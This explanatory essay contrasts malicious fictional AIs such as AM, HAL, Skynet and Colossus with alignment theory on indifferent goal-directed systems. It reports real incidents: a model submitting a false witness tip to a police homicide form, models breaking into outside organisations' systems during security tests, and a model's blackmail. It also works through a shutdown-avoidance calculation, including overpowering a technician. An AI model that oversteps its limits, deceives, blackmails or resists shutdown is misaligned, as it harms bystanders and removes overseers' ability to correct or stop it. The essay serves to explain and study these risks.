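# Malicious and triumphant AI in fiction, and what it leads people to expect

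## Hostile machines in fiction and the question of malice

Hostile machines are among the oldest characters in science fiction. The best known are computers and robots that turn on the people who built them, and some of them hate human beings, say so at length and enjoy winning. Researchers who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) mostly worry about a system that harms people because they are in the way of its goal. Both stories can end with everyone dead, but the machine's reason for causing harm differs, and that reason determines which warning signs to look for and which precautions could work.

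Harlan Ellison's 1967 short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" depicts an unusually pure case of machine hatred. The United States, the Soviet Union and China build three supercomputers to run a third world war, and these merge into one conscious machine named AM. AM kills everyone on Earth except five people, whom it keeps alive for more than a century to torture them. Scientific American's *Neuroscience in Fiction* quotes a speech that AM delivers inside the narrator's mind, which includes the line "LET ME TELL YOU HOW MUCH I'VE COME TO HATE YOU". AM says that if the word "hate" were engraved on every nanoangstrom of its 387.44 million miles of printed circuits, it would not equal a billionth of the hate it feels.

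In a real case late on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reported that the model was being tested on inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One of those pages dealt with a real homicide. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The page did not describe a suspect. Anthropic's instructions forbade the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not forbid sending forms.

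Police found the tip in their records, marked as spam, and it had never reached an investigator. But a false witness statement can waste detectives' time or raise a family's hopes, and the department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports Anthropic's interpretation of the transcript, which is that the model was producing example content and was not trying to deceive anyone. Anthropic is judging its own product, and it allows that its interpretation may change. Still, the episode can be explained without a grudge, because the task called for plausible entries in forms.

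### What counts as malice

Malice is wanting another's harm for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. A neighbour who poisons a rose bed only to make its owner miserable acts from malice. AM fits the definition, even though Ellison gives it a grievance. In a passage that the study guide LitCharts reproduces, the narrator explains that people gave the machine sentience but left it trapped and unable to use its creativity, and that it "had sought revenge". This grievance explains where the malice came from, but it doesn't make the torture a means to something else, because AM gains nothing else from torturing its victims for a century.

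Fiction tends to add taunting and triumph to malice, which strictly needs neither. Taunting is speech by which a hostile character humiliates its victim and shows that it enjoys its power. The rose poisoner is malicious but may never say a word to anyone. Triumph is a victory that the victor recognises and savours, so a thermostat that warms a room to twenty degrees achieves its outcome without triumph. AM both taunts and triumphs. Its speech about hatred is a taunt, and the narrator concedes near the end that "AM had won", although four of its five victims have by then escaped it by dying.

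Explaining the researchers' worry requires different terms. A goal-directed system selects actions by how well they bring about some outcome. A car's satellite navigation, for example, compares routes by arrival time and switches to another when a road closes. A final goal is something the system pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it pursues only because it helps to reach something else. If a woman takes extra shifts to pay for a flight to see her sister, the visit is her final goal and the money is an instrumental one.

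A machine's final goal can be very simple. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, imagines an artificial intelligence whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate the digits of pi for ever. Survival can be a final goal or only a means to one. Bostrom observes that people usually value staying alive for itself, whereas a machine might not, but would still have a reason to keep running because it could not count sand if it were switched off.

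Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intended. A video site has a small case of it if its owners want contented viewers but its recommendation program maximises minutes watched. Anthropic had another case in July 2026, when a homicide file contained an invented witness that nobody at the company wanted there. The word does not imply ill will. A misaligned system could in principle be malicious, if hurting people were somehow its final goal, but that is one possibility among a great many.

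In Scientific American, the neuroscientist Susana Martinez-Conde questions what motivates AM in Ellison's story. Living things seek pleasure and avoid pain, she writes, but a conscious machine without emotions might not feel like doing anything, and so might never turn on anyone. This is a fair criticism of AM. Stories often give a machine both self-awareness and passions without explaining how they are connected. But her point is no reassurance about machines in general, because a machine can act without feelings. The navigation system reroutes without wanting to, and Claude Haiku 4.5 sent its form whether or not it has feelings.

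Ellison compared AM to the unloved child of a family, and a human being in that position might well grow up furious, so AM's rage seems natural to readers. Bostrom warns against attributing human motives to machines in this way, and borrows an illustration from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The covers of old pulp magazines sometimes showed a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and assumed the alien would too, without asking what a giant insect would desire. Readers of Ellison may be making a similar mistake about resentment. On Bostrom's account, an artificial mind need not care at all about captivity, insult or reputation for their own sake, and its motives could be stranger than any alien's, since an alien would at least have evolved.

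### Indifference, negligence and self-protection

Much harm that looks hostile to the people it affects is not malicious. One way to tell is to ask how the agent would react if it could get everything else it wanted without hurting anyone. Someone who poisons roses to hurt their owner would be disappointed.

An indifferent agent would take whichever route to its goal was easier, harmless or harmful, because the harm would neither attract nor deter it. A contractor who drains a marsh to build a car park has nothing against the frogs, and would leave them in peace if the dry field next door cost less. Researchers mostly have this kind of indifference in mind when they describe a dangerous AI.

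Negligence is a failure to take care that someone ought to have taken, as when a landlord never has the boiler checked. A negligent person would gladly have avoided the harm but did not think hard enough about it. Because negligence presupposes a duty, the term fits the people around an AI system better than the system itself. In the Philadelphia case, it is fair to ask whether whoever let a model use live websites with no rule about forms was negligent. The police department's complaint about the delay also raises the question of human negligence.

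Recklessness is closely related to malice, and the word is already applied to machines. Anthropic used it in an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into outside organisations' computer systems during security tests, defining it as a propensity to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm. The company rated the conduct as serious misalignment but found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) drew the same conclusion about a comparable incident at OpenAI.

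Such findings are limited because a model's written reasoning is weak evidence of its motives. Anthropic came to regret its own first statement on the incidents, which made strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote. Its later work relies partly on a test similar to the one above. Researchers re-ran the models from points in the record with the evidence altered, to see whether their actions changed. The model with the most worrying record continued despite strong hints that its targets were real, and stopped only when the evidence became unambiguous. That is bad conduct by any standard, but a malicious system would have had reason to continue after learning that its victims were real.

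Hostility adopted for self-protection is the hardest of these to tell from malice, because the attacker does mean to hurt the victim. A householder who strikes a burglar intends the blow, but only as a means of protection, and stops when the burglar runs. An AI that attacked its operators to avoid being switched off would be dangerous in the same way, even if it did not hate them. In principle, it would leave them alone once they could no longer stop it or no longer wanted to. AM, by contrast, began tormenting its victims when they could not threaten it at all.

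### From Frankenstein to The Matrix

The hostile machine in fiction descends from the living creature in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818). The scientist Victor Frankenstein assembles the creature and abandons it, and it takes revenge by killing people he loves. He also refuses to make it a mate, fearing that their descendants, "a race of devils", might endanger the whole human species.

Samuel Butler applied that fear to machinery, but without the motive of revenge. In his 1863 article "Darwin among the Machines" and then in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), he suggested that machines were developing far faster than living things ever had and might one day supplant humanity. The people of Erewhon ban them as a precaution. The mathematician Alan Turing, who helped found computer science, cited the novel in 1951 when he predicted that machines would at some stage take control.

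Angry machines returned in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", from a Slavonic word for forced labour. Čapek's robots are manufactured servants who rise up, kill nearly all of humanity, and in doing so lose the secret of how to make more of themselves. The plot is a workers' revolt with artificial workers, and many later stories of machine uprisings follow its outline.

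In the 1960s the hostile machine became a computer without a body, often a military one. Three of the best known appeared in successive years and have different motives. Colossus, in a 1966 novel and a 1970 film, is a defence computer built to prevent war. It does so by seizing control of the world and offering humanity a choice between peace under its rule and death. AM, from 1967, is the only one of the three that hates people. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), kills most of its crew after concluding that their willingness to disconnect it endangers the mission. In the 1973 film *Westworld*, an amusement park's robots kill guests because of a malfunction, with hardly any motive.

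*The Terminator* (1984) made the hostile machine world-famous. Its unseen villain, Skynet, is a defence network that becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war. In the 1991 sequel, it starts the war to protect itself when its operators try to shut it down. In *The Matrix* (1999), machines keep humans asleep in a simulated world and draw power from their bodies. The machines treat people mainly as a resource, although one program, Agent Smith, speaks of them with disgust.

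On a strict reading, the most famous plots contain less malice than their reputation suggests. Scientific American lists HAL, the Terminator and *The Matrix*, and names the machines' contempt or outright rage towards their creators as a frequent element of such stories. Contempt and rage do appear in places, but HAL acts to protect a mission, and Skynet, at least in the sequel, acts to protect itself. Audiences may remember that the machines were enemies and add the hatred themselves, much as the pulp artist added the alien's desires.

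Arguments about AI that bring up the Terminator often confuse four questions that should be kept apart. The first is what the stories show, which can be answered by reading and counting. The second is whether the stories match what researchers fear. A story can describe a real danger even if it gets the machine's motive wrong. The third is what people believe, which is hard to tell from a poll because someone who says that AI could end civilisation has not yet said what they think the AI would want. The fourth is whether, if many people do expect a machine that hates them, they learned this from films and novels. They might instead have imagined how they would feel in the machine's place.

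Until recently, all of these questions were about human audiences. AI models now learn from enormous quantities of human writing, including fiction. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic has traced blackmail by one of its models to internet text that portrays AI as evil. If that is right, stories about malicious machines can affect how real machines behave, whatever effect the stories have on readers.

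## How novels, films and games portray hostile machines

People often forget why fictional machines turn hostile. Many can picture the chrome skeleton in *The Terminator*, but few could repeat a character's brief explanation of why the machines went to war. The table below compares eleven well-known hostile machines, from a 1920 play to a 2025 film, on four points: the motive the writers give it, whether the machine wants harm for its own sake, whether it taunts people, and whether it wins.

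The entries for AM and HAL are based largely on passages that Ower's *Manacle-Forged Minds* quotes, with page numbers, from Ellison's story and Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2001*. The other entries are based on the familiar plots rather than the scripts, so the borderline ones are open to dispute.

| Machine and work | Motive supplied | Harm for its own sake? | Taunts? | Wins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
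| The robots, *R.U.R.* (1920) | To stop serving people and become masters | No, though their leaders voice contempt | No, but they proclaim their victory | Yes, but they cannot make more robots |
| The linked computer, Fredric Brown's "Answer" (1954) | None, though it stops a man from switching it off | No sign of it | One boastful sentence | Yes |
| AM, "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) | Revenge for having a mind and no way to use it | Yes | Yes, at length | Yes, though four of its five victims escape by dying |
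| HAL 9000, *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) | Protecting the mission (film), or relieving guilt and avoiding disconnection (novel) | No | No | No |
| Colossus, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) | Preventing war | No | No, but it lectures and threatens | Yes |
| Skynet, *The Terminator* (1984) and its 1991 sequel | Protecting itself from people | No | No | Almost, until human survivors defeat it |
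| SHODAN, *System Shock* (1994) | Ruling as a god | Partly | Yes, constantly | No |
| Agent Smith, *The Matrix* (1999) | Destroying the rebels so that he can leave the simulation | Partly | Yes | No |
| GLaDOS, *Portal* (2007) | Running tests | Partly | Yes, constantly | No, but it survives |
| Ultron, *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015) | Bringing peace by getting rid of humanity | Mostly no | Yes | No |
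| The Entity, *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025) | Control, as far as the other characters can tell | No sign of it | Hardly | No |

AM is the only one of the eleven that plainly wants harm for its own sake, but three others come close. SHODAN runs the space station in *System Shock*. After a corrupt executive has a hacker remove its ethical limits, it decides that it is a god and plans to replace humanity with creatures of its own design. Killing people serves that plan, but SHODAN also mocks the player, which has no practical purpose and which it seems to enjoy.

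In *The Matrix*, Agent Smith confides to the captured rebel Morpheus that he hates the simulated world and can't stand the smell of the people in it. He is interrogating Morpheus to get the access codes to the rebels' city, because its destruction would let him leave.

GLaDOS, which runs the laboratory in *Portal*, insults the heroine throughout the game and tries to burn her alive when she has finished its tests. At the end of the 2011 sequel it has her at its mercy but, unlike AM, lets its captive go, because killing her has proved too difficult.

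The machines that taunt people in these works seldom win. AM, SHODAN, Agent Smith, GLaDOS and Ultron all taunt at length, and of those five only AM wins. The other winners are Karel Čapek's robots, Colossus and the computer in Brown's story, none of which acts mainly out of hatred. Eleven famous titles can't establish a rule, and a different eleven might not fit the pattern as well, but there are plot reasons for villains that talk to tend to lose.

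### AM and Colossus

AM starves its five prisoners and then sends them food that tastes of "boiled bear urine". It builds a giant bird out of old myths to frighten them, and it has turned one of them, once a brilliant scientist, into something half ape. The best evidence of its malice comes at the end, after the narrator and the only woman in the group kill the other three to spare them more torment, and the narrator then kills her as well. AM is furious at losing the people it wanted to hurt, which an indifferent machine would have no reason to be, and it turns the narrator into a blob of jelly that cannot kill itself.

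Ower argues that AM's hatred is really envy, because the prisoners can love, imagine and die, and AM cannot. AM even amputates parts of its own circuitry, which Ower takes as a frustrated wish to destroy itself. The torture does not seem to be a means of relieving AM's misery, since Ower finds that it only magnifies AM's pain. Envy is also a common reason for malice in people, and someone who ruins a rival's wedding out of envy still wants it ruined.

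Unlike AM, Colossus has no wish to hurt anyone, but it gains complete power over humanity. In the 1970 film, the United States hands control of its nuclear missiles to a computer inside a mountain, so that no human panic or error can start a war. Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart called Guardian and insists on a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, each computer fires a missile at the other's country, and one missile destroys a Soviet oil complex and the town beside it. The governments restore the link. When technicians later try to disarm the missiles in secret, Colossus detonates two in their silos as punishment.

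It then tells the world in a broadcast that it was built to prevent war and has done so. It promises to deal with famine and disease next, and predicts that people will come to love it. The film ends with its designer, Charles Forbin, refusing.

Colossus kills only to enforce obedience, and it would have killed nobody if everyone had obeyed from the start. It takes over the world while still pursuing the purpose it was given. Boyd, in *What 100 Years of Movies Say About the Probability of AI Doom*, writes that Colossus doesn't merely malfunction but concludes that peace requires domination. Colossus is misaligned because its builders wanted both peace and to keep governing themselves, but gave it only the first aim.

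Colossus shows no sign of enjoying Forbin's humiliation, and treats his feelings as a problem that time will solve. It does make speeches, and a viewer could hear its prediction about love as gloating. Its flat electronic voice makes it hard to judge whether it savours its victory. In *Untold AI video*, Noessel admires the film for the machine's steadiness of purpose. He scored AI films and series up to 2018 by how well their messages matched the recommendations in published AI manifestos, took off points for myths, and multiplied the result by the critics' rating. *Colossus* came third.

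### HAL and Skynet

HAL's motive is far more explicit in Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2001* than in Stanley Kubrick's film. In the film, HAL tells the surviving astronaut, Dave Bowman, that the mission is too important for Bowman to endanger it, and the film explains little more. The Conversation's *What 70 years of AI on film can tell us* (2024) calls HAL's motivations ambiguous. In the novel, the computer has something close to a nervous breakdown.

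Ower traces how HAL breaks down. HAL exists to supply the truth and takes pride in it, but has orders to hide from the two astronauts who are awake that the voyage's real purpose is to investigate evidence of intelligent life beyond Earth. The conflict gives it a feeling that "in a human being, would have been called guilt". Contact with Earth keeps reminding HAL of the conflict, so it tries to cut the radio link. That forces it to tell outright lies, which torment it more than silence did, and it murders the astronaut Frank Poole to conceal the sabotage. When Bowman threatens to disconnect it, HAL panics and tries to kill everyone else. It thinks disconnection means death because its designers never told it that they could switch it on again.

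HAL has no wish to hurt the crew in either the novel or the film. Ower judges it harshly for feeling no pity and quotes its epitaph for Poole, "He was an excellent crew member," which is chilling but hardly a taunt. In the novel, the killings might never have happened if someone in Washington had let HAL tell the astronauts why they were going. Clarke gave his computer a fear of disconnection. Bostrom's sand-counting machine would have reason to stay switched on even without such a fear, an idea that researchers develop under the name of instrumental convergence.

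Skynet never speaks in the first two *Terminator* films, so the audience learns its motive only from other characters. In the 1984 film, a soldier from the future named Kyle Reese tells the heroine, Sarah Connor, that the defence network became intelligent, saw all people as a threat and decided to exterminate them. Reese grew up after the war and is repeating what he has heard. In the sequel, a Terminator that now works for the human side explains that when people tried to shut Skynet down, it launched missiles at Russia because it knew the Russian reply would kill its enemies at home.

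Self-protection may not explain everything Skynet does next. Reese says its machines herded survivors into camps and killed them there, long after the people who could have shut it down were dead. But the survivors are a real danger to Skynet. By 2029 they have beaten it, so it sends a killer back in time to prevent the birth of their leader. Skynet is ruthless whether or not self-protection explains the killings, and neither reading attributes hatred to it. Reese says the Terminator itself feels no pity, remorse or fear.

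Retellings have changed this motive in opposite directions. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) describes Skynet as a "malevolent" superintelligence, in a passage warning readers not to mistake film plots for scientific hypotheses. For *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani had a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, recall dilemmas from science fiction. In the model's version, Skynet declared that it was not driven by malice and wanted to preserve life on the planet. The researchers point out that this is a mistake, since the film's Skynet sees humans as a threat to itself. Scholars disagree about whether *The Terminator* is a good comparison for real AI, but the debate should at least start from the film's actual plot.

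### How often fictional machines are hostile

About half of the AI characters in films are villains. Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies* trained a model to read more than 24,000 film summaries on Wikipedia, find those with an AI character and class the character as friend or foe. The share of foes has stayed steady for seventy years, although AI characters have become more common and now appear in nearly 15 per cent of mainstream films.

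Classifying machines as friends or foes is too coarse to capture their motives. AM and Colossus fall into the same category, and *Terminator 2* doesn't fit well in either, because one Terminator tries to kill a boy and another protects him.

In *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025) found 113 films about robots or AI on the film database IMDb and used software to group passages with similar words from 565 pages of synopses. The largest of the six groups, which they named "antagonist", held 27 per cent of the classified text. Its typical words included "shoot", "gun", "grab" and "run", and it came mainly from the *Terminator* series, *RoboCop* and the animated film *9*. The second largest, which they named "support", held 22 per cent and came mostly from *Star Wars*, in which robots help the heroes.

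These are shares of text, so films with longer synopses count for more. The method also seems better at detecting physical violence than danger, since a machine that conquers the world through its government does little grabbing or shooting. *Colossus* and *2001* ended up in the smallest group, "institution", where the typical words include "computer", "president" and "military".

Machines look much friendlier in the sample from *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022). The team worked with seven experts from Japan's association of science fiction writers to collect 115 fictional AIs from works published between 1912 and 2019. Of these, 93 first appeared in novels and only seven in films. Two experts then rated the machines on a five-step scale from 0 to 1 for features such as consciousness, language, human shape and friendliness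 to people, and their ratings agreed closely.

The researchers used a statistical method to sort the 115 machines into four clusters. The largest, human-like characters, had 46 members and averaged 0.84 for friendliness. Infrastructure, meaning AIs that run buildings or networks, averaged 0.82. Simple machines averaged 0.58, and "buddies", such as talking cars and aircraft, averaged 0.56. The overall average is about 0.73, so the typical machine in this collection gets on well with people.

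HAL is one of the buddies, and Skynet belongs to the friendly-looking infrastructure cluster. These odd placements arise because the clusters depend on many features at once, including whether a machine has a body and a network connection. Skynet resembles other infrastructure in everything except its treatment of humanity. A more serious problem is that the experts picked works for variety, influence and originality. That is a sensible way to survey the range of ideas in a genre, but it can't show how often readers meet a friendly robot.

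Portrayals also vary by country. Almost half of the works that Osawa and colleagues collected came out in Japan. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasts the hyper-aggressive machines of Western stories with those of Japanese stories, which more often appear as friends or tools, and gives the robot cat Doraemon as an example. More recently, the University of Tsukuba's *Human-AI Relationships in Fiction* described some AIs in films, animation, literature and games as supporters, companions and even equal partners.

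Western audiences also know plenty of friendly machines. *Artificial intelligence in fiction* (Hermann, 2021) reports a representative survey in which Germans named the best-known AIs in science fiction. The leading names were the Terminator, R2-D2 from *Star Wars*, the talking car KITT, the android Data from *Star Trek*, Agent Smith, and Sonny from *I, Robot*. R2-D2, KITT, Data and Sonny side with humans throughout, or nearly so, and the Terminator joins them in the sequel.

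Outright victory for the machine is uncommon in film. Boyd classified the endings of 157 films with AI in them. In 81 the heroes avert the threat, in 56 the AI never threatens humanity as a whole, and in 20 it wins in some irreversible way, as in *The Matrix*, where it has won before the film begins. Among the films with such a threat, the AI wins about one time in five. The exact figures deserve some caution, because Boyd runs a fan site and elsewhere in the same article gives the number of films as 61, but the general pattern, in which the machine nearly wins and then loses, is familiar to filmgoers.

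The machines behave much worse when researchers look only at moral dilemmas. Sermanet and colleagues asked their language model for works in which a robot or AI makes an ethical or unethical decision, and obtained 824 titles, 95 of them scientific books rather than fiction. Human raters judged the possible decisions for a sample of 51 dilemmas, and what the fictional machine had done matched their view of what it should have done only 21.2 per cent of the time. But the list would have left out robots that do routine work and never face a dilemma. The model also worked from memory, which can be very inaccurate, as its version of Skynet shows.

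Rebellion is only one of the fears about AI in fiction. Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works, some of them non-fiction, and identified four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope that AI will give them very long lives, but fear losing their identity in the process. They hope to be free of work, but fear becoming redundant. They hope that machines will satisfy their desires, but fear that people will then have no use for one another. They hope for power over others, but fear that the AI will turn against them. Only the last of these fears involves a hostile machine, and the other three could come true even if machines did exactly as they were told.

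### Why writers choose malice and speech

Hermann argues that writers start with the dramatic story they want and then design the AI it requires, often a humanoid robot or an almighty system. If that is right, the machine's hatred and speeches should serve a purpose in the plot, and a writer who leaves them out should need something else to serve it.

The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* notes that screen stories need something to look at, and that storytellers in general favour human actors in human dramas. Skynet is a computer network with no body, so the makers of *The Terminator* had Arnold Schwarzenegger play a machine it sends, and Boyd observes that audiences remember his face. A face can also suggest feelings that the plot does not need, as in *The Matrix*, where Hugo Weaving's sneer does as much as his lines to make Agent Smith seem hateful.

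The main villain of the latest *Mission: Impossible* film has no face. The Entity is a program that has spread through the world's computer systems and is about to start a nuclear war. Stat Significant found it boring because it had nothing but a master plan, and missed the charisma of human villains such as Hans Gruber in *Die Hard*. That is one viewer's opinion, and E. M. Forster had made a compelling story about a faceless machine long before. In "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live underground and worship the vast system that keeps them alive, until it breaks down. The system isn't hostile to anyone. The drama that a villain would otherwise provide comes from a mother and son who disagree about the system.

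A villain with a face still has to let the audience know what it wants. Ellison could have AM break into the narrator's mind, and Clarke could tell his readers that HAL felt something like guilt. Film-makers have fewer ways to show a character's thoughts, but a single taunting speech can reveal what the machine wants, how powerful it is and what it thinks of its victims. Game designers have an even stronger reason to make the villain talk. The heroine of *Portal* never speaks and meets no other human, so GLaDOS has to supply the instructions, the plot and the jokes over a loudspeaker.

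Keeping a hostile machine silent can make it more frightening but harder to understand. Kubrick's HAL kills three sleeping crew members without a word, while their monitors go flat and a screen reports that their life functions have ended. The scene would be much less frightening if HAL gloated, but viewers still disagree about why it killed them. Skynet's silence is less of a problem, because Reese explains the war in a few sentences between chases. In *The Final Reckoning* the explanations take far longer, and Stat Significant complains of scene after scene in which the heroes debate what the Entity is planning. A silent machine seems to force the writer either to leave its motives unclear or to have other characters explain them, and it leaves the audience free to imagine a motive of its own.

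The heroes usually need a chance of winning, which is hard to arrange when the enemy is far cleverer than they are. Making the villain vain helps. In *The Matrix*, Agent Smith takes out his earpiece to tell Morpheus in private how much he despises humanity, so he doesn't hear that rescuers are attacking the building. A program concerned only with the access codes would have kept the earpiece in. Taunts give the heroes time, and sometimes information, which is probably much of the reason so many of the machines that taunt lose.

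The computer in *Colossus* has no such moment of vanity. It sees through every plot against it, and the only victory left to Forbin is to refuse to love it. That plot can sustain a bleak film of about a hundred minutes, but not a series of adventures. Brown's "Answer" is only about a page long. Scientists link all the computers in the universe and ask whether there is a God, and the machine replies that there is one now. When a man leaps for the switch, lightning kills him and fuses the switch shut. A story this short can end in total defeat because the reader has had no time to hope for anything else.

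A story can also keep the fight balanced without making the machine foolish. In the television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016), the heroes have a superintelligent AI with firm limits on what it may do, and they pit it against another that seeks absolute control to prevent terrorism. Noessel put the series first in his ranking and found none of the usual myths in it. The series ran for five seasons, which suggests that audiences will follow a machine that acts for a reason other than hatred.

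Audiences already understand why a servant might resent a master, so a slave revolt like the one in *R.U.R.* needs little explanation. The Royal Society finds the same rebellion in the *Terminator* films and the *Westworld* television series. Among the human-like machines that Osawa and colleagues collected, the most common job was housework, followed by outdoor physical labour. Machines with jobs like these can easily stand in for mistreated people, which is how Hermann reads many film robots. The anger in such stories belongs to the people the robots represent, which may be why it feels so natural in a machine.

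In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager breaks into a military computer and starts what he thinks is a game of nuclear war, which the computer sets about winning with real missiles. Boyd points out that the machine isn't evil and is merely playing the wrong game. It is not a slave and has no grievance, and the heroes can't defeat it in the usual way or appeal to its sense of justice. Instead, they have it play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that some games have no winner. It then simulates every possible nuclear war, finds that none has a winner, and calls off the launch.

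## How a goal-directed system can do harm without malice

The computer in *WarGames* almost destroys the world by trying to win a game. The mathematician Norbert Wiener described a similar danger more than twenty years before the film, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He expected that learning machines would one day help decide when to launch a nuclear attack. Nobody could train them on real nuclear wars, so their makers would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice everything else, including the nation's survival.

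Wiener compared such machines to the magic in old tales, which grants exactly what someone asked for. In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a boy enchants a broom to carry water. The broom has no malice, but the boy almost drowns because he doesn't know the spell to stop it. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for money and gets it as compensation when factory machinery kills his son. Wiener's own example is more likely to happen. A factory that makes as many bottles as it can might, also without malice, bankrupt its owner, who learns from the unsaleable stock that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

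Wiener thought much of the danger came from speed. A machine may act faster than its owner can understand what it is doing, so the owner has to be sure beforehand about "the purpose put into the machine". But his bottle factory would stop if the owner pulled the lever in time. Later writers asked what would happen if the factory were intelligent enough to take the lever into account.

### From goals to harm

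The argument has four steps. A machine's intelligence does not determine its goals. Most goals, however different, give a machine reason to use the same few means. People can interfere with those means. A sufficiently capable machine may therefore harm people without having any feelings about them.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that intelligence does not determine goals. In Bostrom's version, how intelligent a machine is puts almost no limit on what it could ultimately be trying to achieve. He uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. A locksmith can use the same skill to let a family back into their house or to burgle it.

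Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that a machine with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. Many people doubt this because they feel that a brilliant machine would see that counting sand is pointless, or that killing people is wrong. Bostrom cites the philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire. The thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. There might be moral truths that would move anyone who fully grasped them, but a machine might plan superbly and still lack the ability to grasp them.

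The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man could still be excellent at arranging for his pains to fall on Tuesdays. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean only this sort of competence.

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible, not what is likely. Bostrom also thought in 2012 that a machine with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to build than one with human-like values. Large language models have made that less obvious, because they learn a great deal about what people value from human writing, and it would be hard to give one the sole goal of counting sand. Still, the thesis allows for a model that knows what people value without sharing those values.

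The next step is what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence, the idea that most goals favour the same means. The computer scientist Omohundro (2008) had introduced it with a robot that only plays chess, arguing that even such a robot would be dangerous without special precautions. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) predicts that the robot would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, much like a "human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

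A robot whose goal is to play chess well has reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire more computing power, because it can't play when it is off and plays better with more computing power. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reports that his nine-year-old nephew understood the point about switching off and explained it to his friends, while some adults at his lectures stood up, red in the face, to argue.

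Bostrom lists five means that would help with a wide range of goals: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and gaining resources. Omohundro illustrates the second with a system that loves books and an arsonist who could persuade it to burn them. That change would be a disaster by the system's present standards, so the system has reason to prevent it. A misaligned machine would have the same reason to stop a programmer from correcting its goal.

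Omohundro called tendencies such as avoiding being switched off "drives", but Bostrom thinks the word is misleading because it suggests an urge. Hardly anyone feels an urge to fill in a tax return. People do it because not doing it would cause trouble that interferes with nearly everything else they want. A machine could likewise avoid being switched off because that would interfere with its goals, without feeling any urge to survive.

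A machine pursuing a goal could have two reasons to harm people without malice. People are possible threats, because they can switch the machine off, change its goal or build a rival. They are also made of matter and live among things that the machine could use, so it could have a reason to harm them even if they surrendered. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this second point in a 2008 essay, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", where he wrote that an AI needn't love or hate human beings to have another use for their atoms.

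Bostrom illustrates this with a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It might cooperate with people for years because cooperation brings it more digits. If it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity, its behaviour would change at once, although its goal would be the same. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the AI researcher Stuart Russell gives the everyday example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. The robot has a reason to keep itself switched on, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off.

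The conclusion includes the word "may" because the machine has to understand that people could stop it, be able to do something about that, and give too little weight to the people concerned. Russell's robot might meet none of these conditions if it is an ordinary machine in an office kitchen.

### Three hundred units or nine hundred

Suppose a machine makes 100 units of a product a day and chooses its actions only by the total number of units it will make. It could run for ten days, but its owners plan to switch it off at the end of day three. It can prevent this by spending one of those three days disabling the switch, during which it makes nothing. It would then make 900 units instead of 300.

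If the system accepts the switch-off, it makes 3 × 100 = 300 units. If it prevents the switch-off, it works for nine of the ten days and makes 9 × 100 = 900. It will therefore prevent the switch-off, and the calculation that leads it to do so includes no term for fear, pride or resentment.

The machine would make the attempt even if it were unlikely to succeed. A failed attempt leaves it with 200 units, because it has wasted a day and is still switched off on day three. If the chance of success is *p*, the attempt brings 200 + 700*p* units on average, which is more than 300 whenever *p* is above one in seven, so the machine would try even a plan that fails five times out of six.

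Now suppose that the machine also enjoys hurting people, and values each person it hurts as much as 50 extra units. It can deal with the switch either by rewiring it or by overpowering the technician who guards it, and either takes a day. It could then spend another day attacking the four other people in the building.

| What the machine does | Units made | People hurt | Score if indifferent | Score if each person hurt adds 50 |
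|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the switch-off | 300 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Rewires the switch | 900 | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| Overpowers the technician | 900 | 1 | 900 | 950 |
| Overpowers the technician, then attacks the other four | 800 | 5 | 800 | 1,050 |

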